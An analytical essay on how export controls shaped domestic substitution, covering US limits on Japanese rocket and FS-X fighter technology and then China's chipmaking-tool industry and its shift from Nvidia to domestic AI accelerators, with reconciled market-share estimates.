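Japan's first attempts at a satellite launcher failed three times in a row in the late 1960s. In July 1969 the United States agreed to let Japan have unclassified rocket and satellite technology. Japan promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on, or any rocket made with it, to a third country without American agreement. "The World and Japan" Database (1969) reproduces the notes the two governments exchanged.

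Japan's N-I rocket, which used technology from America's Thor-Delta, flew seven times from 1975 to 1982, and all eight flights of its successor, the N-II, succeeded. But the United States withheld guidance and re-entry technology, which is also useful for missiles. Under the policy set out in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, Japan would also need American approval to launch satellites for anyone else, so it could not freely sell launches.

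Japan developed the H-II, its first large liquid-fuel rocket made entirely with domestic technology, partly to escape these conditions. Tomifumi Godai, an official of the Japanese space agency, told the Los Angeles Times (*Japan Rocketing Into New Market*) that with its own launchers Japan could "do away with the restrictions". Denial thus helped produce a domestic substitute, though Japan had first spent two decades learning from American rockets.

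The substitute, the H-II, worked technically but did badly as a product. RAND's *Japan's Space Program* (2005) notes that Japan had meant it to compete in the international launch market. It flew only seven times between 1994 and 1999, far too few for a serious competitor, and two of those flights failed. Poor reliability and high costs led Japan to replace it with the H-IIA, which first flew in 2001. The American restrictions had kept Japan out of the launch business, but removing them did not bring in customers.

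### Flight-control software for the FS-X

In the FS-X programme of the late 1980s, Japan and the United States jointly developed a fighter based on the American F-16. Washington released more than it had in earlier fighter deals, including some design and software data. But it refused to release the source code for the digital flight controls, according to *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Those controls use a computer to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, so the aircraft could not fly until Japan had written its own code.

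By 1995 American officials considered that code the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, which took place that year. Aviation Week's *Japanese Air Force Reports on F-2 Fighter* observed that the aircraft, now called the F-2, showed Japan could write such software. Denial did produce a new Japanese skill in the narrow area of what Washington withheld.

Japanese industry gained the skill, but the aircraft was expensive. By 1992, development costs had risen about 70 per cent above the original estimate of $1.1 billion, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992). American companies eventually received about 40 per cent of the development work, worth $1.2 billion. That implies a total of around $3 billion, although a stronger yen accounts for some of the rise in dollars. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) projected that a similar American share of production would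 be worth $4.1 billion, which implies a production cost of nearly $80 million for each of the 130 aircraft the Japanese cabinet had approved. Japan allowed almost no arms exports at the time, so its own air force was the only customer.

The skill may have helped Japan in later bargaining. According to The War Zone's *Lockheed Offers Japan Access To F-35 Code*, Lockheed offered access to code from the F-35, a newer and much more secret aircraft, when Japan was planning its next fighter. This fits Park's model of the chip war, which predicts that a supplier will make a better offer to a customer that has learned to do without it. But Lockheed was also competing for a large contract and might have made the offer anyway.

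### Protection at home and denial from abroad

MITI's tariffs and exchange controls had some of the same effects as a foreign embargo, as the theory of protection suggests they should. Japan's experience shows that a government able to control imports, organise finance and bargain for patents can align an industry without a foreign embargo.

Protection and denial differ in what they let through. MITI reversed CoCom's priorities by restricting finished computers and bringing in patents, production tools and designs. It sheltered Japanese manufacturers from competition with IBM while they learned from the technology IBM licensed to them. A state that wants to weaken its target has good reason not to offer that combination.

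Exports also separate the Japanese successes from the disappointments. Fujitsu sold mainframes in the United States, where buyers compared them with IBM's. The H-II rocket and the F-2 fighter, the projects whose designs foreign denial shaped most, depended on the Japanese government for nearly all their orders. Rockets and fighters are hard to export for other reasons too, but with few outside customers, there was less pressure to cut costs.

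It is hard to tell whether Japanese buyers would have stayed with domestic products in a fully open market. The government ended import quotas on computers in December 1975 but kept limiting foreign suppliers through administrative measures. Around 1980, Motorola's share of the Japanese chip market was still low, and Texas Instruments was not doing much better, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992). Japanese chips were good by then, but the old ties and official preferences remained.

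Japan could protect its market in this way only while the United States kept selling technology to a country that restricted American goods. By the end of the VLSI project, American chipmakers were calling it a trade barrier and objecting that they could not use its patents. In January 1980 MITI announced that it would license the patents to them.

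## Did the controls bring China's chipmakers and toolmakers together?

Until 2018, China could buy most of the chipmaking tools it wanted, as Japan could in the 1970s, and its government spent far more on chips than MITI ever did. Yet its chipmakers and toolmakers did little business with each other. They now do a good deal, especially in etching and thin-film deposition, although the most widely quoted figure makes the change look about twice as large as it was.

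### A target without buyers

The Chinese state ran a series of chip programmes from 1990 to 2014, all of which missed their goals by a wide margin, according to the Hoover Institution. In 2014 the government tried again with a $21 billion investment fund, usually called the Big Fund. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025.

A roadmap for the plan also set targets for tools, according to a CSIS summary. Engineers name each generation of chips, or node, after a nominal size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half the tools for the 90 to 32 nm nodes before 2020. In 2021 Bernstein Research put China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools at about 10 per cent.

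Little of the early money reached toolmakers. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that most of the state's investments in toolmakers came from the fund's second phase, which began in 2019 with another $35 billion.

More money might not have changed what chipmakers bought. In Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* (2021), a manager at one chipmaker said that Chinese factories used to choose only the machines that Samsung, Intel and other leading companies used. The manager asked who would "bother to use and try these local-made machines" when they might affect production quality.

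A national target gave such a manager little reason to change, because no single factory was to blame if the country missed it. Officials also struggled to tell which toolmakers deserved help. According to CSIS, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had dealt with this by rewarding companies that exported, because demanding foreign customers would not buy bad products. Chinese toolmakers had hardly any foreign customers, so officials and chipmakers lacked that evidence of quality.

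### What buyers learned from each cut-off

The ZTE ban of April 2018 showed Chinese companies that Washington could bring one of the largest of them close to bankruptcy within months. That July, a newspaper belonging to China's science ministry began a series on 35 technologies for which the country depended on foreigners, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. Companies reacted first by hoarding, buying far more chips and tools than they needed. Semiconductor executives called this "non-market demand", and it brought domestic toolmakers no orders.

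American controls gave Huawei a strong interest in chipmaking tools, which it had never needed to buy itself. The United States put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, but American chipmakers went on selling it chips that they made abroad, according to CSIS. Huawei replaced other American chips with its own designs, which TSMC manufactured. In May 2020 Washington therefore stopped foundries that used American technology from making Huawei's designs, and in August it extended the ban to any chip made with such technology. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 per cent in 2021. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019. Its chip designs were among the best in the world, but they were of little use without a foundry, and every advanced foundry depended on American machines.

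SMIC faced milder restrictions. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from sending it an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, but the strictest terms applied only to items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below. Few machines fit that description, since a factory can often use more than 90 per cent of its tools for both older and newer nodes. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. SMIC could therefore keep buying American products, and by July 2022 at the latest it was selling 7 nm chips.

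The October 2022 rules affected even machines that Chinese factories had already bought. They restricted spare parts, software updates, maintenance and advice for advanced production lines, so American toolmakers suddenly had to withdraw support from customers. Even a large stockpile of machines offered limited protection if nobody could repair them.

In 2023, Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, recommended that factories buy Chinese tools where possible, tools from America's allies next, and American ones only if necessary. Japanese and Dutch controls that year removed many of the allied tools for advanced production, leaving factories with fewer alternatives to Chinese ones. The former Naura employee who recalled that SMIC used to take little interest in Chinese machines said this changed in 2023, when factories "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers", according to Reuters'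 *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025).

When Washington tightened the rules again in December 2024, Chinese companies reacted much more calmly. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei’s mission to boost China’s tech prowess* reports that some toolmakers announced they had already replaced the American components in their machines. They were also advertising to nervous customers, but a toolmaker could hardly have made that claim in 2022.

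### YMTC's campaign against American parts

YMTC makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. It opened in Wuhan in 2016, and around 2020 its head of supply chains said more than 80 per cent of its equipment came from the United States and Japan, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top memory chip maker can’t wean itself off US for now*.

By then YMTC was a year into its effort to replace American suppliers. No significant American controls applied to the company when the effort began in 2019, so it was acting on fear alone. At least 800 people worked on the effort full time, including staff from YMTC's Chinese suppliers. They traced parts down to the screws and bearings and scored every supplier for political risk, with American parts scoring worst. YMTC's engineers also inspected Chinese toolmakers' factories to check that the toolmakers had reported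 the origin of their parts truthfully.

After Wuhan's first Covid lockdown ended in April 2020, YMTC stationed hundreds of engineers inside its plant, many of them from small Chinese toolmakers. They worked in three shifts to rebuild the production process with as many domestic machines as possible. Managers raised the target for domestic tools almost every month. The toolmakers gained long access to a modern production line and a customer who wanted their machines to succeed, neither of which they had been able to get with money.

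YMTC relied only partly on Chinese toolmakers. It kept building production lines with American equipment because that was the quickest way to expand. It also shared a warehouse with SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers, where they stored parts they might soon be unable to buy. YMTC's own review found no ready domestic source for high-end lenses, precision bearings, good vacuum chambers and several other components.

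The state was also closely involved. The Big Fund owned 24 per cent of YMTC, and YMTC's executives went to Beijing every month to report on their progress. The threat of denial persuaded the company's managers and also gave the state, as a part-owner, a reason to press them. An ordinary company with private shareholders might not have gone to such lengths over a ban that had not happened.

When the ban came in 2022, YMTC lost all American equipment and servicing. It had to drop its plans for a chip with 232 layers of memory cells, and Apple cancelled an order of chips for iPhones. Three years of preparation had not protected YMTC's best product. But the company recovered, and by September 2024 it had brought out 232-layer designs, while AMEC, Naura and another Chinese firm, Piotech, were handling more of the main production steps, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking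 technology* (2024). YMTC still relied on important machines from ASML and Lam.

YMTC now wants 70 per cent of its tools to be Chinese but still depends on foreign ones for advanced flash memory, as Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. Its dealings with toolmakers are probably the clearest case of alignment in the industry, but they do not show that the company is better off than it would have been with uninterrupted American supplies.

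### Trials, borrowed engineers and Huawei

Other chipmakers have since opened their lines to domestic machines. Naura got its etching tools into production at 14 nm, and by December 2025 it was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. Hwatsing, which makes machines that polish wafers flat, says in its 2024 annual report that SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT help its research by using its tools. Naura also makes replacements for worn parts in Lam's machines, which Lam is no longer allowed to service at some Chinese memory plants. This work lets Naura see up close how its competitor's machines behave in use.

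Huawei does much of the organising. In March 2023 the government reportedly put it in charge of a group with SMIC, AMEC and Naura meant to make China self-reliant in chips. Huawei has hired hundreds of engineers formerly at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading American maker of inspection tools, and lends these engineers to its partners. In 2022 one team went to SJ Semiconductor, a little-known chip-packaging company that now offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging, with up to a tenth of TSMC's capacity. Another team helped SiEn, a small chipmaker in Qingdao, reach test production at 14 nm.

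Huawei's engineers sit in on several chipmakers' technical meetings, so they can carry what one factory has learned to the next. That may make up for chipmakers' reluctance to share trial results with their competitors. Huawei needed all of its partners to improve, and it did not compete with them as long as it owned no large chip factory.

Huawei is now building a large manufacturing complex in Shenzhen, which has unsettled the rest of the industry. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes two camps. Around 2,000 companies and about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography have gathered around Huawei, with support from the state planning agency. The older firms around SMIC rely more on the industry ministry and the Big Fund. The camps cooperate in some areas, but they compete for money, influence and engineers. If the Shenzhen factories succeed, Huawei may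 take most of its advanced orders away from SMIC.

This is far from a united industry. Two camps could both do well in a market as large as China's, and toolmakers can sell to both. But each camp's machines may improve more slowly, as when the ten buyers split between two toolmakers. Some work does span both camps. On 24 November 2026 China introduced its first quality management standard for chipmaking equipment, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026). Naura led the drafting, which may make the standard easier for Naura to meet than for its smaller competitors.

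### The purchase rule and the ban

The state has also become better at telling factories what to buy. By 2021 people in the industry understood that at least 30 per cent of the tools in a new plant should be Chinese, although this appeared in no official document. The more recent 50 per cent rule is also unpublished, but officials enforce it and, unlike the 2015 target, it specifies which buyers have to comply. A company that wants approval to build or expand a plant has to show through its procurement tenders that it will meet the quota, and officials usually reject applications that fall short.

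Officials relax the quota for the advanced production lines that the foreign controls hit hardest. Chipmakers can still legally buy most foreign tools for older lines, but there the quota pushes them to buy domestic ones. The two pressures therefore fall largely on different factories, and together they leave few chipmakers free to ignore domestic tools.

The effects of Beijing's quota and the American restrictions are hard to separate in any one toolmaker's results. One of Reuters' sources said the quota had sped up Naura's progress in etching, while a former Naura employee credited the American restrictions. Both could be right, since Beijing would have found it harder to impose a 50 per cent quota on companies that trusted their foreign suppliers.

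Some buyers go beyond what either government requires. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales in China were still growing, but far more slowly than they would be if Chinese customers were not designing American equipment out of their factories. Some customers ask foreign suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

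CSIS's figure for 2025 is 35 per cent, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. This is much higher than most other counts, mostly because they measure different things.

Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives the same 25 and 35 per cent but describes them as shares of the number of tools installed at factories in China, rather than of spending. 이 (Lee, 2026), in the South Korean news report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, compares the two measures using data from the Chinese research firm JW Insights. In 2025 domestic tools made up 35 per cent of installed machines but only 23 per cent of Chinese companies' equipment spending that year. The market research firm MIR found a similar share of spending, according to *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯.

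| What the figure measures | Data from | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on wafer-processing tools in China | MIR | 10% in 2021, 21% in 2025 |
| Spending on tools by all customers in China | CSIS | 9.6% in 2023 |
| Spending on tools by Chinese companies | JW Insights | 23% in 2025 |
| Number of tools installed in China | JW Insights | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 |

CSIS's figure of 10–15 per cent for the years before the controls matches the estimates of the domestic share of spending, so comparing it with 35 per cent probably mixes a share of spending with a share of machines. Measured by spending throughout, the domestic share roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent to a little over 20.

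A rough check for 2024 supports the lower figures. China bought $38 billion of chipmaking products from five leading foreign suppliers that year, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The industry association SEMI put the whole Chinese equipment market at $49.55 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same goods, but they leave about 23 per cent for all other suppliers, including smaller foreign ones. A domestic share of 25 per cent by value is therefore very unlikely.

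It is also unclear whether the count of machines covers every tool in Chinese factories or only those installed during the year. If it covers every tool, a ten-point rise in one year is enormous. Even if factories had added 30 machines for every 100 they already had, about two-thirds of the new ones would have had to be Chinese. The figure is easier to believe if it covers only machines installed that year. The average foreign machine would then have cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one, which seems reasonable because the most expensive tools are nearly all foreign.

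### Etching ahead of lithography

The domestic share of spending on etching tools rose from 10 to 37 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to MIR, while the share for cleaning tools rose only from 23 to 30. CSIS puts the domestic share for etching and deposition tools at about 40 per cent. In early 2026 the share was still below 25 per cent for inspection tools and for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer, according to China's semiconductor industry association. The share for lithography tools was far lower.

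Chinese firms' world market shares follow the same order. The earlier figures below are from CSET's 2025 analysis, and the later ones are from its update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Type of tool | Earlier share of world sales | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 1.5% (2022) | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | under 3% (2019) | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 2% (2019) | 9.8% |
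| Lithography | close to zero (2019) | 0.2% |

China buys about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese toolmaker that sold only in China could hold more than a quarter of that market with a tenth of world sales. The data exclude tools that companies make for their own use, so they may miss some of Huawei's work.

Tools in the same category can differ greatly in how hard they are to make. In 2024, Chinese firms had about 10 per cent of the world market for one common kind of deposition tool, but less than 1 per cent for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips.

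By withholding EUV machines, the Dutch government may have helped Chinese firms that were already learning to make etching and deposition tools. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each pass needs extra etching and deposition, so the denial raised demand for those tools.

Domestic tools are still most common in older production processes, but they have progressed faster than people in the industry expected. In 2023 executives doubted that Chinese firms could supply even 5 per cent of the tools for the 28 nm node within three years. Naura alone now reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. Furnaces are among the simpler tools, however, so the executives may still have been right about the production line as a whole.

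A state-backed company in Shanghai has started to manufacture immersion DUV lithography machines, the type SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. The 2015 roadmap had called for such machines before 2025. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly also built an EUV prototype with parts from old ASML machines. Starting DUV production is still a long way from supplying a chip factory with machines that run reliably. In 2025 state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts, but these were worth only about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000), so most must have been for parts.

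China's best chips still depend on ASML's machines. SMIC has enough of them to process roughly 70,000 advanced wafers a month, but it pushes them beyond what ASML designed them to do. *Innovation under Pressure* describes the resulting yields as low and inconsistent. It also found that, as of early 2026, nobody had taken apart a Chinese product and clearly identified a 5 nm chip that SMIC had made in commercial quantities.

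### Full order books and foreign competitors

China's toolmakers report record orders extending into 2027, though late deliveries of components may delay them, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). Export controls are only part of the reason for these orders. Demand for AI chips has also caused a worldwide shortage of equipment, and some Chinese factories are turning to domestic machines because foreign ones are hard to get.

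Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent. Most of their gross margins did not rise (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). The two largest jumps in profit came mostly from items unrelated to equipment sales. If larger orders were already making each machine much cheaper to produce, margins should have improved, unless toolmakers were passing the savings on to customers or using them to fund price wars with one another.

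Five of Japan's largest toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, 12 per cent less than the year before. This was their first decline, even though China's total spending on equipment hardly changed in 2025. Tokyo Electron, the biggest of the five, got 27 per cent of its revenue from China in the first quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 50 per cent in 2024.

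American toolmakers have done better, which counts against the idea that Chinese buyers are mainly avoiding American suppliers. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Lam's total revenue grew by 24 per cent and China's share of it rose from 26 to 34 per cent, which means Lam's sales in China rose by about 60 per cent. Applied Materials also sold more there in its latest quarter, and KLA sold slightly more. Lam makes the etching machines that AMEC and Naura are trying to replace, so Chinese factories are buying more from both American and Chinese suppliers.

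Some of these purchases are probably stockpiling before the next American rule. The difference between Japanese and American sales may also reflect what each country makes. Japanese firms used to dominate the market for equipment that cleans wafers and strips off photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, but analysts estimate that China now supplies about half of its own.

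## Have Chinese AI developers switched to domestic chips?

Chinese AI developers have bought many more domestic accelerators since 2022, just as chip factories have bought more domestic tools. They use these mostly to run finished models and still prefer Nvidia's chips for training their best ones. In 2026 they ordered more of one Nvidia card than the company could make.

### What a developer gives up by leaving Nvidia

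Chip designers advertise an accelerator's speed as the number of calculations it can do per second when all its circuits are busy. In practice, the circuits are often idle because they are waiting for data or another chip, or because the software is badly tuned.

The software problem starts with CUDA, the programming system that Nvidia released in 2007. A language model repeats a few operations billions of times, so programmers write short programs called kernels for those operations and tune them to one chip's design. Most researchers never see the kernels, because they work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls them automatically. A standard model can therefore move to a Chinese chip with few changes. But a laboratory that invents a new kind of layer must write the kernel itself or wait for the chip's supplier to do it.

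Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, and Cambricon's is NeuWare. Moore Threads built its own, MUSA, to resemble CUDA so that programs would be easier to convert. When a supplier fixes a fault that one user found in such software, every other user gets the fix too. Accelerator buyers therefore gain a lot from choosing the same supplier, probably more than buyers of etching machines, which each factory has to adjust to its own production line.

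Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users, because the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word the model produces. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 68 times a second. The Ascend 950PR, as Huawei announced it in September 2025, reads 1.6 terabytes a second and could read the same model about 23 times. Industry analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), but the 950PR is not comparable in memory speed. Huawei planned a second version with much faster memory for late 2026.

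The thousands of chips used to train a model have to exchange results constantly. Huawei is good at connecting chips because it has long made network equipment. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system of the time joined 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but used almost four times the electricity.

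Unreliable chips also slow long training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. After each one, training had to resume from the last saved copy of the model. If the chips had failed twice as often, Meta would have restarted about every hour and a half.

### Weaker chips for the Chinese market

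The October 2022 rules restricted an accelerator only if it reached thresholds for both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of the computing power of the A100 and H100. Chinese developers therefore still had little reason to look for other suppliers. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

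Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but more and faster memory, so it is poor at training models but good at running them for users. Washington stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in April 2025, then reversed its position in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that July that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In the example of the ten chipmakers, this amounts to keeping a weakened foreign machine on sale so that nobody switches. Beijing understood the purpose. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia within weeks over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged firms from buying the chip.

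Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter to October, when it could legally sell them again. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

### The H200 as a test

The H20 was a mediocre chip, so its failure is weak evidence of whether Chinese buyers would return to a good one. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. At the end of 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and Washington later approved ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The arrangement includes a 25 per cent tariff, which the US government collects by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

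Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips as still negligible in mid-July. That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. The first chips arrived in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

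By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. She said it was no longer shipping any but did not explain why.

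The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. A year earlier, an eight-card H200 server had cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $35,000 per card. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 cards. The chip alone costs less than its share of a server, so the number sold was probably higher, but still far below 600,000. Nvidia may not have booked the rest as sales, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

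If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was responsible for most of the shortfall. Even if all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, Beijing would have let in only one in seven of the chips that had reached Hong Kong or the mainland. Prices also show that buyers had not lost interest. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for that eight-card server, three times the price a year earlier.

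When Washington relaxed its controls, Chinese companies did not return to their old buying pattern, mainly because Beijing had imposed its own restrictions. The H200 episode therefore does not show whether buyers would abandon domestic chips if neither government restricted purchases. A fair test would require ample supplies of both H200s and Huawei chips, but China is so short of computing power that its companies would probably buy all the H200s they could get without cancelling any Huawei orders.

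### Three million cards from three customers

Chinese companies could more freely buy the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card for professional desktop computers, because the United States allows its sale to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders totaled more than six million, while Nvidia indicated it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

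These orders almost certainly exaggerate demand. Six million cards is about as many accelerators as all of China would buy in eighteen months at its early 2026 rate. Nvidia had warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, which gives a customer who wants 100,000 cards a good reason to order a million. But some purchases are firm, such as the 20,000 cards that Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed in October it would buy.

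The same companies had turned down a very similar card, the RTX 6000D, a year earlier. 권 (Kwon, 2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since stopped making the 6000D, and its price in China has doubled. Since the new card performs about as well, buyers' greater interest must come from the growing shortage of computing power, and perhaps from less official pressure. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told companies to stop buying the 6000D.

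Chinese companies plan to use the new card mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Beijing wants them to use domestic chips for this work.

### Who sells the most

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. He has also said that its share of the data-centre market fell to effectively nothing. But 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC that give Nvidia 34 per cent, or 678,000 accelerators, in the first half of 2026. Huang was lobbying to end the controls and had reason to stress the harm they did. IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they include banned ones such as the B200 and B300.

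Huawei came second with 28 per cent, or 572,000 accelerators. Alibaba's chip designer T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together these five Chinese companies had 47 per cent, and IDC tracks six other Chinese makers, so domestic chips very probably made up more than half of the market.

Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer accelerators than in the first half of 2025. Huawei sold at most 270,000 more, so it replaced at most about half of Nvidia's lost sales. If Nvidia's chips are on average more powerful, counting chips also overstates the domestic share of computing power.

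Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that TrendForce, another research firm, expects Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take 56 per cent of the market in 2026, and internet companies' own designs to take another 23 per cent. TrendForce divides the market differently from IDC and seems to put chips like T-Head's in a separate category, which may explain why Cambricon ranks behind T-Head in IDC's figures but near the top in TrendForce's.

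| Source and period | Kind of figure | Foreign share | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | Estimate | Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about 40% |
| TrendForce, 2025 | Estimate | 34% | 66%, including internet companies' own chips |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | Count of chips | Nvidia 34% | At least 47%, of which Huawei 28% |
| TrendForce, 2026 | Forecast | 21% | 79%, including internet companies' own chips |
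| Bernstein, 2026 | Forecast | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |

Bernstein's forecast of an 8 per cent share for Nvidia in 2026 looks too low if it refers to the number of chips. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing after June, Chinese companies would have to buy about 8.5 million accelerators that year for its share to fall that far, and they bought about two million in the first half. Bernstein may be measuring spending, or leaving out chips that reach China unofficially.

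### Training on Nvidia, answering on Huawei

Chinese AI developers have switched to domestic chips far more for inference than for training. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese accelerators outsell foreign ones in China, but the most advanced models still depend on Nvidia. Beijing's import policy reflects the same division. Officials wanted less dependence on American technology but were still willing to let companies buy H200s for training.

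DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, then built on V3 to make R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after that, officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference. The attempt is now more than a year old, and Huawei has since released better chips.

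Some developers have trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei used about 6,000 of them to train Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters. The speech-recognition company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models entirely on domestic hardware. In January 2026 Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, released an image generator trained on Ascend chips from start to finish.

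Washington had put Huawei, iFlytek and Zhipu on the Entity List, adding iFlytek in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's export versions or rent its chips abroad, so they had less need to put up with the difficulties of using domestic chips. This fits the claim that firms switch when they lose access to foreign chips, but three companies is a small sample, and Huawei had a strong reason to use its own chips anyway.

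Inference is easier to move than training because the model no longer changes. Engineers can spend weeks tuning the model to a new chip and then reuse that work for months, and a chip that fails interrupts a few answers instead of a whole training run. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model in September 2025, Huawei and Cambricon both had software ready to run it that day. They could hardly have done this without working on the model before its release, so it is a good example of coordination between a developer and domestic chipmakers.

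Market shares inside China don't count the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere have needed an American licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for some American companies. If Washington enforces the rule well, Chinese developers will lose much of their access to the best training chips and have a stronger reason to get Huawei's chips working. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

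### Eleven suppliers and no common software

Chinese buyers have moved away from Nvidia without settling on a replacement. A kernel tuned for an Ascend chip will not run on a Cambricon one, and the companies do not agree on what kind of chip to build. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes a choice between graphics processors like Nvidia's, which can do many kinds of work, and chips specialised for a narrower range of tasks. China's internet companies favour specialised chips, many of which they design themselves.

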